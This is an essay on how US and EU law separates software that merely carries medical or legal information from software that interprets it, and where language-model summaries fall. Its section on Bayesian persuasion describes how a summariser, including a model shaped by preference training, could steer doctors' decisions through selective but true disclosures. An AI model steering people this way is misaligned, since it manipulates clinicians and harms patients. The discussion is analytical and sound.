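# Passing information along and making a judgment: where the law draws the line for AI systems

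## What the distinction is and what depends on it

Many laws in the United States and Europe treat a service that only carries information more lightly than one that interprets it. For example, a newspaper is legally responsible for what it prints, but a telephone company is not responsible for what its customers say on calls. Lawmakers have drawn comparable lines for medical software and legal work, most of them before software could write a paragraph of its own. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can pass a text along, pick out parts of it, shorten it and give advice on it, sometimes in a single reply. Regulators, courts and the companies that sell these systems now face the practical question of which side of the lines they fall on.

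Suppose a doctor has to decide whether a 71-year-old woman is fit for a knee replacement. Another hospital sends the patient's 40-page file. On page 23, a cardiologist describes the narrowing of her aortic valve, through which blood leaves the heart, as severe. According to a note on page 31, a different team is assessing her for a kidney transplant. Most of the rest is old blood tests, discharge letters and drug lists. The software that brings the file to the doctor could do any of six things with it.

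### The six operations

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | With the patient's file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | A file and an address | The same file in another place | All 40 pages arrive in the doctor's inbox |
| Convert | A file in one format | The same content in another format | Scanned pages become searchable text |
| Retrieve | A collection and a query | The passages that best match the query, in their original words | A search for "heart valve" brings up four passages |
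| Rank | A set of items and a way of scoring them | The same items in an order | The cardiologist's letter comes first, a five-year-old blood test last |
| Summarise | A long text, often with an instruction | A shorter text meant to stand in for it | Half a page on the patient's history |
| Recommend | The file, medical knowledge and a decision to make | A proposed course of action | "Postpone the operation until a cardiologist has seen her" |

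A *conduit function* moves, stores or displays information without interpreting it. An *analytic function* interprets, evaluates or weighs information, or draws a conclusion from it. Few people would dispute that forwarding is a conduit function and recommending is an analytic one, but the four operations between them are harder to classify.

Even conversion that looks mechanical can lose content. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, describe an assistant they built into the record system of a Brussels university hospital. The standard software that converted the hospital's guidelines and procedures into searchable text left out many of the images and tables.

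Retrieval means finding the passages in a collection that best match a query. Simple systems compare words. Others convert the query and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. Retrieval can also mean fetching a known record, such as last Tuesday's potassium result. According to MedTech Dive, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, counts retrieving data as a form of transfer. Unlike fetching a record by its date, searching for the best match depends on a view about relevance.

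Ranking puts retrieved items in an order, usually by a computed score. The order matters most when the list is cut off. For a question about a patient, the Brussels assistant takes up to 20 documents from the hospital's record and stops adding text at 50,000 characters. At 2,500 characters per page, the 40-page file would be twice that limit, so half of it would not reach the language model. For medical literature, the assistant gives the model a list of document names and has it pick the top three.

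A language model is a system trained on text that writes an output word by word from an input. During training, a program adjusts the model until it predicts well which word comes next in a great many existing texts. Further training steers it toward useful answers. In use, the model receives an instruction and any retrieved passages, then computes how likely each possible next word is. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. OpenAI has described ChatGPT to a court in much the same way, as "predicting the most appropriate sequence of words", according to Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*.

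These systems are hard to classify because the same mechanism produces a copied sentence, a summary and a proposal for treatment, and the user's request largely determines which of them appears. In the one-month pilot of the Brussels assistant, 28 physicians started 482 conversations. They opened 29.5% of them by requesting a summary, 29.2% by requesting specific information, 25.1% by requesting possible diagnoses and 15.1% by requesting help in drafting notes. Griot and colleagues report that the purpose sometimes changed during a conversation. A regulator therefore has to either put all these uses under one label or classify each function separately, which can mean dividing up a single conversation.

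A summary is a shorter text meant to stand in for a longer one, and it can leave information out or get it wrong. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of real patient records. One summary left out an assessment for a kidney transplant that a source note had mentioned. Another described the narrowing of a patient's aortic valve as moderate when a cardiology note had called it severe. Reviewers counted 46 comments about missing information and five about invented or erroneous information. The tool ran on a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so the counts are a poor guide to current models, but the difference between the two kinds of error still applies. A doctor who checks the summary against the file can catch the word "moderate", but an omission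 leaves no sentence to check, and Kahl and colleagues consider missing information harder to detect.

The invented kind is usually called a *hallucination*, a statement in a model's output that its sources do not support. Such a statement can still be true. The Brussels assistant once reported that doctors were considering palliative care for a patient. Nothing in the record supported this, but the attending physician said that it was true and that nobody had written it down yet.

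Even an error-free summary can become a recommendation. *MedAssist*, a system for making sense of health records, produces summaries that highlight "potential treatment strategies" alongside the patient's history, so a doctor who asked only for a shorter file would also receive suggestions about treatment.

### What turns on the classification

In the United States, software that counts as a medical device may need FDA clearance or approval before it can be sold. Software that only transfers, stores, converts or displays data from medical devices does not count as a device. FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems* gives examples, such as storing blood pressure readings for later review. Some *clinical decision support* (CDS) software, which gives health professionals information or recommendations about patient care, is not a device either. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists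 patient summaries and even prioritised lists of treatment options among the functions that can fall outside the device rules. They must meet four statutory conditions, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses data is therefore not automatically regulated as a device. European law can be stricter. The Brussels hospital notified its assistant to the Belgian medicines agency as an in-house medical device, with a risk profile that corresponds to class IIa, the second lowest of the European Union's four classes.

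For online services, the distinction affects who is liable for a false statement. *Lunney v. Prodigy*, an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the graded scale that American courts long used. A newspaper was historically liable regardless of fault. A bookshop or library was liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the material was defamatory, and telephone and telegraph companies were largely free of liability. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US statute of 1996, gave online services broader protection. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information" that someone else provided, as Schneier recounts in *AI and Liability*. The protection applies only when the information came from someone else. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reports that a Munich court held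 Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the text that Google's language model writes above the ordinary search results, because the court regards them as Google's own content. Google said it would appeal.

Work either requires a professional licence or is open to anyone. *Unauthorized practice of law* means doing, without a licence, work that statute reserves for licensed lawyers. Anyone may give a neighbour a copy of a statute, but telling the neighbour which motion to file may require a licence. The insurer Nippon Life has sued OpenAI, and the case depends partly on whether ChatGPT engaged in unauthorized practice in Illinois. The suit was still pending when Kalish wrote in October 2026. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*.

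These rules also apply at different times. A device maker may have to satisfy the regulator before the first sale, even if the product never harms anyone. A company answers for a false statement only after making it. Under licensing rules, even sound legal advice can be unlawful if the adviser is unlicensed. A summary that satisfies one of these bodies of law may therefore breach another, and its accuracy will not always be a defence.

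### Why lawmakers favoured conduits

Lawmakers and judges have had three main reasons for treating leniently those who only pass information along. These reasons usually apply together, but any one of them can be missing when the others are present.

A carrier cannot check everything it carries. In 1999 the New York Court of Appeals compared the e-mail service of Prodigy, an early online service, to a telephone company, and reasoned that forcing such a service to screen millions of messages would serve the public badly. This reason is weaker when software has to process the content to do its job. A language model that summarises the patient's file processes every word of it, so its operator can hardly claim that the text went unexamined. The software still cannot examine the patient's heart to see whether the cardiologist was right, but the operator can test whether the summary matches the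 file. Being unable to check is therefore a much better excuse for errors in the file than for errors that the summary introduces.

Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10% of AI Overviews and applies that rate to more than five trillion searches a year to estimate 16,000 faulty summaries a second. This assumes that every search produces an overview, so the figure is best treated as an upper estimate, but even a far smaller number would be too many for people to review. Schneier does not think this justifies leniency, and argues that a company unwilling to stand by its system's statements need not offer the service, even if some uses would no longer be profitable.

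Conduits are also useful. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published, covers "mere conduit" services, caching (temporary storage) and hosting, and its preamble acknowledges that people use them mainly for "legitimate and socially beneficial purposes". Usefulness is a sound reason to protect a service from crushing liability, but a weak reason to favor conduits in particular. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records* describes how laborious it is for clinical staff to read whole records, and how they can miss relevant entries even with a search function. A good summary is more useful than a faithful copy to a doctor with 40 pages to read and a few minutes to do it. If social benefit justifies light treatment, some analytic functions deserve it more than conduits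 do.

The last reason is that someone else wrote the words. In a ruling in the same dispute, reproduced by FindLaw, a lower New York court saw no potential for liability unless the service had an "editorial or at least participatory function" in spreading them. When a carrier only relays a message, the injured person can in principle sue whoever wrote it. This works well for a forwarded file, because the cardiologist signed the letter. It fails when a summary changes the letter's "severe" to "moderate", because no doctor wrote "moderate". Retrieval and ranking fall in between. Every passage on the screen has a human author, but the service chooses the passages and their order, and that choice can be harmful even when every sentence is accurate.

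### Three questions that laws run together

The contrast between carrying and interpreting involves three separate questions, which later sections take up in turn. Did the service change the content? Whose statement is the result? And how much did it affect the decision?

The patient's file shows how the answers can differ. If the software ranks the cardiologist's letter last, the letter is unchanged and still the cardiologist's, but the doctor may stop reading before reaching it and approve the operation. If a conversion drops a table of blood results, the content has changed although nobody has made a new statement. If a model writes a new summary and the doctor reads the original pages instead, the service has made its own statement but hasn't affected the outcome. If the software displays one sentence from page 23 exactly as the cardiologist wrote it, "not fit for surgery until I have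 seen her", the service has added nothing to the sentence, but displaying it could determine whether the doctor approves the operation.

Existing rules tend to start from one of these questions. FDA describes a medical device data system as a product that does not modify the data, which is a test of change. Section 230 depends on whether another person provided the information, which is a test of authorship. The conditions for clinical decision support concern influence. The software must let professionals review the basis of its recommendations so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. The reason for that condition is *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system, which FDA expects to be stronger when a decision is urgent.

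Problems arise when the answer to one question is used to answer another. FDA's *Step 5*, part of an online guide for software makers, treats software that prioritises patient information on a display covering several patients as a regulated function because it involves "analysis or interpretation". Reordering a list doesn't change its entries, but the guide notes that staff typically use such displays for active monitoring, where the order can determine which patient they attend to first. This is a good reason for oversight, but it concerns the software's influence on staff, so a maker who looked only for changes to the data would miss it.

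## Moving and converting data without interpreting it

The strictest legal definition of a conduit function comes from American rules on hospital equipment. A *medical device data system* (MDDS) carries readings from devices such as ventilators and blood pressure monitors to wherever staff need them. FDA's *Identifying an MDDS* reproduces the original regulation, which allows the system to transfer, store or display medical device data and to convert the data from one format to another "in accordance with a preset specification". The system may not control or alter the devices it connects to. For example, it can relay a command from another device to an infusion pump, but it cannot issue one.

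### From the highest risk class to no device at all

FDA wrote this definition to relax the rules. US law places a new type of device in class III, which requires FDA approval before sale, unless the agency reclassifies it. Until 2011, software that only copied readings into a database formally belonged in class III. FDA's *Medical Devices; Medical Device Data Systems* (2011) moved such systems to class I and exempted them from review before sale. Makers still had to register, run a quality system and report serious incidents, and a hospital that wrote its own data system counted as a maker. FDA reasoned that these products contained no new or unique algorithms, and that the main risk was badly built software that lost or garbled data, which ordinary quality control could deal with.

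In return for this lighter treatment, FDA kept the category narrow. It described an MDDS as a "communication conduit" and removed the word "exchange" from its proposal because it might suggest a more active role. An MDDS could turn readings into a PDF or into HL7, a standard format for health data, but it could not turn a table of numbers into a graph. FDA said that flagging, prioritising and plotting "add value or knowledge to the existing data". The system could sound an alarm about its own malfunction, but not about a patient's heart rate. If a bedside monitor raised the heart-rate alarm, the system could pass it on as it would a routine reading, "without analysis or specific recognition of the intent or significance of that data".

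The rules then loosened twice more. In *Medical Device Data Systems, Medical Image Storage Devices* (2015), FDA announced that it would not enforce even the class I requirements, because the risk to patients was low. In December 2016 Congress added section 520(o)(1)(D) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act through the 21st Century Cures Act. Under that section, software for transferring, storing, converting or displaying test results and other device data is no longer a device, "unless such function is intended to interpret or analyze" those data, results and findings. The section also covers a health professional's findings about the data, so software may transmit a cardiologist's reading of a heart scan on the same terms as the measurements.

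Much of the 40-page file in the knee-replacement example consists of letters and notes, which fit better under a neighbouring provision, reprinted in FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019). Under that provision, software that serves as the equivalent of a paper medical chart is not a device if health professionals created or reviewed the records, the software belongs to a certified system, and it is not intended to interpret or analyse the records for diagnosis or treatment.

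Section 520(o)(1)(D) mentions only "converting formats" and does not use the words "preset specification". In 2021 FDA removed the exempt software functions from its MDDS regulation (Federal Register, 2021). For software, the phrase "preset specification" remains in FDA's nonbinding guidance, last revised in 2022. The binding test is whether the maker intends the software to interpret or analyse data. The 2011 examples still show how FDA understood the difference between converting data and interpreting it, but a maker could now argue that plotting data on a plain graph neither interprets nor analyses it.

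### The European rules

The Court of Justice of the European Union drew a similar line in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017*, usually called *Snitem*, a case about prescribing software. France required makers to have such software certified. Snitem, a trade association for medical device companies, and Philips France objected that some of it was already a medical device with a CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements, so France could not demand a second approval. The court largely agreed. It held that software that cross-checks a patient's data against the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses, is a medical device in respect of that function, even if it never acts on the body.

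The judges contrasted this with software that only archives, collects and transmits data, and with software that shows the contraindications a drug's manufacturer lists in the instructions for use. Suppose those instructions warn against a drug in severe kidney disease. Software that shows the warning to every doctor who looks up the drug works like a reference book. If it shows the same warning because a patient's blood test indicates severe kidney disease, it performs a device function, since it has compared the patient with a medical standard.

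The Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of EU member states' representatives, applies the same division to the current device regulations in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019), or MDCG 2019-11. Software falls outside the device rules if it only stores, archives or communicates data, performs a simple search, or applies lossless compression, which "allows the exact reconstruction of the original data". The European Commission announced a revision in June 2025 in *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025). Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*, found clarifications but no substantive changes. The Group's May 2025 draft of the revision narrows what counts as simple search. Finding records by their date or author would count, but a search that uses natural language processing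 would not if it contributes to a medical purpose.

In Europe, software that goes beyond this list is a device only if it also acts for the benefit of individual patients and has a medical purpose. Changing how data look for a medical purpose can qualify, but changing it for cosmetic reasons or so that two systems can work together does not readily do so. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group, the risk of harm does not affect whether software is a device. FDA, by contrast, said in 2011 that regulation should depend primarily on the risk to the patient if the software fails.

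### Two tests, and a gap between them

Under the American rule, someone must have set the procedure for handling the data before the data arrived. Under the European guidance, one must be able to recover the original from the result. If *x* is a record and *f* is the conversion, there must be a reverse procedure *g* such that *g*(*f*(*x*)) = *x* for every record. This rules out any conversion that gives two different records the same output.

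A fixed rule lets people check the conversion before anyone relies on it, and means every patient's record is converted the same way. If the original data can be recovered from the output, nothing has been lost. Neither legal system applies both tests in full. FDA's 2008 proposal would have required makers to notify the agency before selling a system that compressed data irreversibly, since the output would no longer be an exact replica of the input. Commenters asked whether that included rounding errors, or losses smaller than the measurement's own margin of error. FDA then dropped the distinction and relied on quality control, so the United States does not require the original data to be recoverable.

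Some operations pass both tests even though both legal systems treat them as analysis. The drug check in *Snitem* can follow a fixed table of interactions and leave the patient's record untouched. If the software copies the record and adds "do not prescribe", anyone can recover the original by deleting the last line. The recoverability test only checks whether a conversion loses information, so a conduit function must also meet a third condition, that it adds no conclusion of its own. FDA's objection to software that adds "value or knowledge" serves this purpose.

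### Hard cases

| Operation | Rule fixed in advance? | Original recoverable from the output? | Conclusion added? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rounding | Yes | Only if the rounding is fine enough | No |
| Colouring abnormal values | Yes | Yes | Yes, about what is normal |
| Fitted trend line | Yes, once someone has chosen the method and period | No, if the line replaces the readings | Yes, about the direction of change |
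| Machine translation | Only with a fixed dictionary | Rarely word for word | Sometimes, when a term is ambiguous |
| Reformatting by a language model | No | Only if the model has copied everything correctly | Sometimes, when the source is ambiguous |

**Unit conversion** meets every test for converting data without interpreting it. Creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, is reported in milligrams per decilitre in some countries and micromoles per litre in others. Software converts the first to the second by multiplying by 88.4, so 1.2 becomes 106.08, and dividing by 88.4 restores the original value. The Medical Device Coordination Group's draft says that converting units does not make laboratory software a device. Unit conversion also fits FDA's description of a preset specification as a "standardized translation", although the agency's examples concern file formats.

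How much information **rounding** loses depends on how coarse it is. If the software rounds 106.08 to 106, a reader who knows that the laboratory reports one decimal place can still work back to the original 1.2. If it rounds to the nearest ten, readings of 1.2 and 1.3 both become 110, and nobody can tell them apart. Even a small loss can matter near a threshold. Cardiologists commonly take an aortic valve area of 1.0 square centimetres or less as a sign of severe narrowing, so rounding 1.04 to 1.0 could move a patient into the severe group even though nobody has interpreted the measurement. American law allows such losses if the maker controls their effect on safety.

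Europe's position on losses is less strict than the phrase "lossless compression" implies. The draft also lets laboratory software calculate an average, even though nobody can reconstruct the individual results from it, because those results remain "available, readable and understandable without the intervention of the software". Recoverability can therefore mean either that the output contains the original or only that the original still exists elsewhere. The second meaning protects patients less, because a busy doctor may never open the original.

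In the United States, **colouring abnormal values** usually counts as more than moving or converting data, even though it follows a fixed rule and changes no numbers. Software with an upper limit of 5.0 would show a potassium result of 5.2 in red, while another laboratory might set the limit at 5.3 and leave the number black. Someone made a medical judgment when choosing the limit, and the software applies it to each patient. FDA says that laboratory software remains a device function if it analyses device data to flag an out-of-range value, although it may still qualify for the separate exemption for clinical decision support. If the laboratory's own equipment sent the flag with the result, the software can relay the flag as a conduit.

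In Europe, whether software counts as a device can depend on who chose the limit it checks data against. The draft allows laboratory software to compare a result with limits that the user has set. Its telemedicine passage warns that threshold alerts with a medical purpose may make a module a device. A hospital that enters its own limits has made the judgment, but if the limits are built in, the maker has made it for every customer.

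**A trend line** can be a plot of a patient's results over time or a line fitted to those results. Plotting only rearranges the results, and the European draft accepts this for laboratory software. FDA rejected it in 2011, which seems too strict if each point keeps its exact value and date. A fitted line also depends on which results are included. For four monthly creatinine readings of 1.2, 1.3, 1.2 and 1.7, the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.14 a month, but for the first three it is flat. Whoever chooses the period therefore decides whether the patient's kidneys appear to be getting worse, and a reader who sees only the line cannot recover the readings. The draft accordingly gives trend analysis in an app for home glucose meters as an example of device software.

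**Machine translation** is easy to misclassify because FDA wrote in 2011 that an MDDS can convert data into "different languages", by which it meant the data formats of different vendors' equipment, not French and English. A fixed dictionary that turns the Dutch label "kalium" into "potassium" counts as converting data without interpreting it. Free text is harder because the translator has to know medical usage. French cardiologists describe a severely narrowed aortic valve as *serré* ("tight"), which a translator should render as "severe". Someone translating that back might well choose *sévère*, which keeps the meaning but loses the original wording. If a word is more ambiguous, the translator can be forced to choose between two clinical meanings, and a reader of the translation will not see that there was a choice.

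### When a language model only reformats

Suppose a doctor tells a language model to put a patient's medication list into a table and change nothing else. This is a request for conversion, and a perfect answer would match the output of an ordinary conversion program. But a conversion program follows instructions such as "copy the third field into the second column", while the model builds the table from the likelihood of each next word. If the software picks words at random in proportion to those likelihoods, the same list can produce different tables each time.

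A maker can remove this randomness by having the software always take the most likely word, but this does not give the software a preset specification. The maker could argue that the rule exists in advance, because training has already fixed the model's internal numbers and the same input in principle gives the same output. This is the best argument for treating the model as a conduit. However, a preset specification also lets an engineer work out the correct output for a new record before running the software, and count any departure from it as a fault. Nobody can do this by reading the model's billions of numbers. A slightly different request or an updated version of the model may also change the result in ways that nobody chose.

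Small error rates matter more when a model converts data than when it holds a conversation. Suppose a model copies each entry correctly 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that it copies all 200 entries in a record correctly is about 82%, so almost one record in five would contain a mistake. Ordinary software can catch many of these mistakes by checking every number and drug name in the table against the source. Such a check can establish that nothing is missing from a particular table, even though no one set the model's conversion rule in advance.

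Turning free text into labelled fields often requires interpretation, whether a person or a model does it. If a note reads "metoprolol 50 mg, takes half", the dose column could contain 50 or 25, and either entry involves a view about what the patient actually takes. Moving data from one set of labelled fields to another rarely raises such questions. A model that copies the doubtful phrase word for word into a remarks column stays closer to acting as a conduit than one that fills every cell.

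The law may still be more lenient than these tests. Section 520(o)(1)(D) and *Snitem* both depend on what the maker intends the software to do. A maker that sells a tool solely for reformatting can reasonably argue that the tool falls outside the device rules and that its mistakes are malfunctions, not interpretations. The European draft lists speech-to-text among communication systems that are normally not devices, even though speech recognition also selects probable words. The argument is weaker for a general chat assistant, which will propose a diagnosis in the same window if the doctor asks for one. Both FDA and the Court of Justice of the European Union allow a product to combine device and non-device functions, but the European guidelines that the court cites make the manufacturer responsible for identifying the boundaries between them.

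A hospital that needs a preset specification can have the model write a short conversion program. An engineer reads and tests the program, and the hospital then runs it on every record without the model. This works well when the source has a regular structure. A short program won't be enough for a medication history scattered over 40 pages of letters, which a person or a model has to read.

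## Why selecting and shortening require a standard of importance

A half-page summary of a 40-page file fails the recoverability test completely, because nobody can rebuild the file from it. That alone does not make summarising an analytic function, since rounding a blood result loses information too. The argument that summarising always involves interpretation has to show something more, that no summary is neutral. It goes like this:

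1. A summary much shorter than its source leaves out some of what the source says.
2. Deciding what to leave out requires a standard for how bad each omission would be.
3. The source does not settle which standard to use, and different standards can produce different summaries.
4. Every summary therefore serves some purposes better than others, even if every sentence in it is true.

### Deciding which losses matter

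Shortening a text does not always lose information. *An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (Graves, Ning and Basu, 2019) gives the example of a weather report that lists high winds, heavy rain, low visibility, a high UV index and a typhoon. A summary can drop the wind, rain and visibility because a typhoon implies all of them, but it has to keep the UV index, which can't be inferred from the rest. Similarly, if nine letters in the patient's file repeat the same drug list, a summary can drop eight copies without losing information. But removing repeated and implied details is not enough to get from 40 pages to half a page. There are far fewer possible half-pages than possible 40-page files, so many different files must end up with the same summary.

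The case for needing a standard comes from rate-distortion theory, which works out how short a message can be when the receiver will accept some loss. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, built it on a function that "measures how undesirable it is" to receive *y* when someone sent *x*. Engineers now call this a distortion function, *d*(*x*, *y*). If the receiver will tolerate an average distortion of *D*, the message needs at least this many bits:

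*R*(*D*) = the smallest *I*(*X*; *Y*) for which the average of *d*(*X*, *Y*) is at most *D*

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits by which knowing the received message reduces uncertainty about the original. Without a distortion function there is no condition to meet, so the answer is zero bits, because the shortest message is an empty one.

One way to measure distortion in speech is to count the words a listener misunderstands. A telephone engineer using this measure can discard parts of the sound that a music producer would want to keep. Even counting wrong characters is a choice of measure, though Shannon noted that people make it tacitly. By that count, changing a dose from 10 mg to 90 mg is no worse than one wrong letter in the hospital's address.

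Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, applied the theory to text. A compressed sound file only has to let a machine rebuild the sound, but people read a summary as it stands, so Arda and Yener measured distortion between the summary and the original. In a toy example with four-digit texts, the average distortion was 0.75 with summaries up to a quarter of the text's length, 0.25 at up to half, and zero at up to three quarters. These figures all depend on penalties they invented for the example. For real news articles, they used an existing penalty, the distance between the lists of numbers that a language model computes for the article and for the summary. They describe the search for the best measure as an active research topic. Researchers usually judge such measures by how well they match human ratings, so the standard still comes from people.

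### Two true summaries with nothing in common

Suppose the patient's file contains four findings and the summary has room for two. The numbers are invented. A finding is "relevant" if it bears on whether and how to operate. The harm is how bad the result would be, on some common scale, if the summary omitted a finding that turned out to be relevant.

| Finding | Chance of being relevant | Harm if omitted when relevant | Expected harm of omitting it |
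|---|---|---|---|
| A. An old injury to the same knee | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B. Mild anaemia | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C. A relative's dangerous reaction to an anaesthetic | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| D. An assessment for a kidney transplant | 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 |

One reasonable standard is to omit as few relevant findings as possible. Under this standard, the summary keeps A and B, which leaves out an expected 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 relevant findings, compared with 1.1 if it kept C and D. Another reasonable standard is to minimise expected harm. Under this one, the summary keeps C and D, which leaves an expected harm of 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, compared with 3.2 if it kept A and B.

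The two summaries have no findings in common, but a reviewer who checked them against the file would find no invented statements in either, so accuracy gives no basis for choosing between them. Some doctors might prefer a compromise. Keeping B and C leaves out 0.8 relevant findings on average and has an expected harm of 1.8. The choice can also depend on a number that nobody has written down, such as the harm of missing C. If that were 9 instead of 20, the expected harm of leaving C out would fall to 0.9, and B would replace C alongside D.

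Different standards of importance can lead to the same summary. Before an operation, severe narrowing of the aortic valve would be included whether the standard was what is likely to matter or what is dangerous to miss. A summary can be neutral between the standards its readers hold if all of those standards lead to the same contents. This becomes less likely as the file gets longer and the summary shorter.

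The example also applies to retrieval and ranking when the screen shows only part of the list. Even a program that just sorts notes by date and shows the ten newest treats older notes as less important, and it could leave out the warning about the anaesthetic if that warning is 15 years old.

A summariser could arguably work without any standard of importance, for example by printing the first line of every page. Graves and colleagues show that any fixed way of choosing summaries is nevertheless the best one under some set of importance weights, because full weight can be given to whatever the chosen summary conveys and none to anything else. They admit that this is "clearly not edifying", and it would attribute a view about what matters in medicine even to the first-line program. Their result shows that every selection has the same effect as some set of priorities, but not that anyone weighed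 anything. A regulator who asks whether software evaluates information therefore still has to look at how it makes the selection.

The best candidate for a neutral standard is mutual information. *COSMIC* (2024) proposes judging a summary by how much information it shares with its source, without naming a task. If the two share a lot, a task done from the summary is likely to turn out as it would have from the source, and in experiments the measure tracked the risk of a different outcome well. But the mathematical guarantee covers all tasks at once, so it can be loose for any one of them. The measure also values facts only by how much uncertainty they remove. Learning a yes-or-no fact that is true of half of all patients removes one bit of uncertainty, while learning one that is true of 10% of patients removes 0.47 bits on average. When space is short, mutual information therefore tends to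 favour the first kind of fact, even if the second is dangerous to miss.

### What a language model can add

Selecting and shortening only take things away, and a theorem seems to say that a summariser can do nothing else. Let *X* be the patient's condition, *Y* the file and *Z* the summary. The *data processing inequality* states that if the summary depends on the patient only through the file, then

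*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

A summary can reveal only what could already be inferred about the patient from her file, because anyone who has the file could run the same software on it. Shannon's version covers operations with a random element, so this is true even if the software picks words by chance.

A language model can still add material because it draws on its training text as well as the file. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes that text as "a vast corpus of human language data". Suppose the file gives a valve area of 0.8 square centimetres and the summary reads "severe narrowing". The model has replaced the measurement with a description that relies on the medical threshold of 1.0, which it learned from other texts.

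The inequality still limits what the model can add about this particular patient. Unless the training texts included her records, any statement about her that goes beyond the file is an inference from it or a guess from what is typical. The Brussels assistant's unsupported remark about palliative care, which turned out to be true, was presumably one or the other. *A Simple Theoretical Model of Importance for Summarization* (Peyrard, 2018) calls any new information in a summary "necessarily biased" because it does not come from the source. Such information can help a reader who does not know the threshold for "severe", but software that adds it is interpreting the measurement.

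### How true statements can steer a decision

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) show that someone can steer a fully rational person without lying. In their example, a prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants to convict only the guilty, knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses in advance how to investigate, for example which witnesses to call and which tests to order. The judge knows how the investigation works, and the prosecutor must report its result honestly.

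Without an investigation the judge acquits everyone, because 30% is below the threshold. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one that has two possible results, "incriminating" and "clearing". Every guilty defendant gets the incriminating result, and so does a share *q* of the innocent. When the judge sees that result, the probability of guilt is

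0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*)

This equals 0.5 when 0.7*q* = 0.3, so *q* = 3/7. The incriminating result then appears in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all cases. Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 60, of whom 30 are innocent. No other investigation could produce more convictions. The judge's estimates of guilt must average 30% over all cases, and the judge convicts only when the estimate is at least 50%, so the share of convictions cannot exceed 0.3 / 0.5 = 60%.

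A summariser can do the same by choosing which true findings to mention. Suppose all of 100 patients' files mention a heart murmur, but only 30 patients have a dangerously narrowed valve. Surgeons postpone an operation when the chance of a dangerous narrowing reaches 50%. The software mentions the murmur for those 30 patients and for 30 of the other 70, and leaves the heart out of the remaining 40 summaries. Surgeons who know how the software selects findings and read only the summaries will postpone 60 operations, although every sentence they read is true. A clinic that earns money from cardiology referrals might benefit from this.

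Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender commits to a rule in advance. Software fits this assumption better than most prosecutors do, because the same version handles thousands of files. The two also assume that the receiver knows the rule, which is much less realistic for a doctor reading a summary. A surgeon who wrongly believed that summaries mention murmurs only when they are dangerous would postpone all 100 operations if the software mentioned every murmur. The 60% upper limit therefore does not hold when readers do not know the rule.

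A language model does not earn referral fees, but its training also influences what it discloses. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) argues that training on human preferences turns a model's text into a persuasion signal of this kind, because it rewards whatever text people prefer. The comparison is loose, since the people who rate answers during training have no stake in whether a particular surgeon operates. There is therefore no reason to expect training to push consistently towards one decision.

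One possible remedy is to state the rule. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), a language model explains its disclosure rule to the person it is trying to persuade. This would correct the surgeon's mistaken belief about murmurs if the model followed the rule it stated. It would not remove the influence entirely, since the judge in the original example knows the prosecutor's rule and still convicts 60% of defendants.

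### Who is speaking in a summary

If true statements can steer a decision, it matters who is committed to them. In everyday conversation this is usually obvious, because the speaker chose the words and means them. The sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) separated three roles in *Forms of Talk*. The *animator* produces the words, as a loudspeaker does. The *author* selects the sentiments and the wording. The *principal* is committed to the position the words express. Someone who reads a deposition aloud in court is only its animator. When an interpreter translates a politician's speech, the politician is the principal, even if an aide wrote the speech and the interpreter chose the words that the audience hears.

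| What the doctor sees | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cardiologist's whole letter | Software | Cardiologist | Cardiologist |
| Three sentences quoted from the letter | Software | Cardiologist for the wording, software for the selection | Cardiologist for each sentence, unclear for the selection |
| "The cardiologist calls the narrowing severe" | Model | Model | Cardiologist for the severity, unclear for the report of it |
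| "Severe narrowing of the aortic valve" | Model | Model | Unclear |

The last two rows differ because of what Goffman calls embedding. A speaker who reports someone else's words embeds that person's claim in the sentence, and that person remains committed to it. Listeners usually take a statement without attribution as the speaker's own view. A summary that names the cardiologist and reports the medical claim correctly therefore keeps a human principal for that claim. If the report is wrong, the cardiologist is not committed to it, and a model probably cannot be committed to anything.

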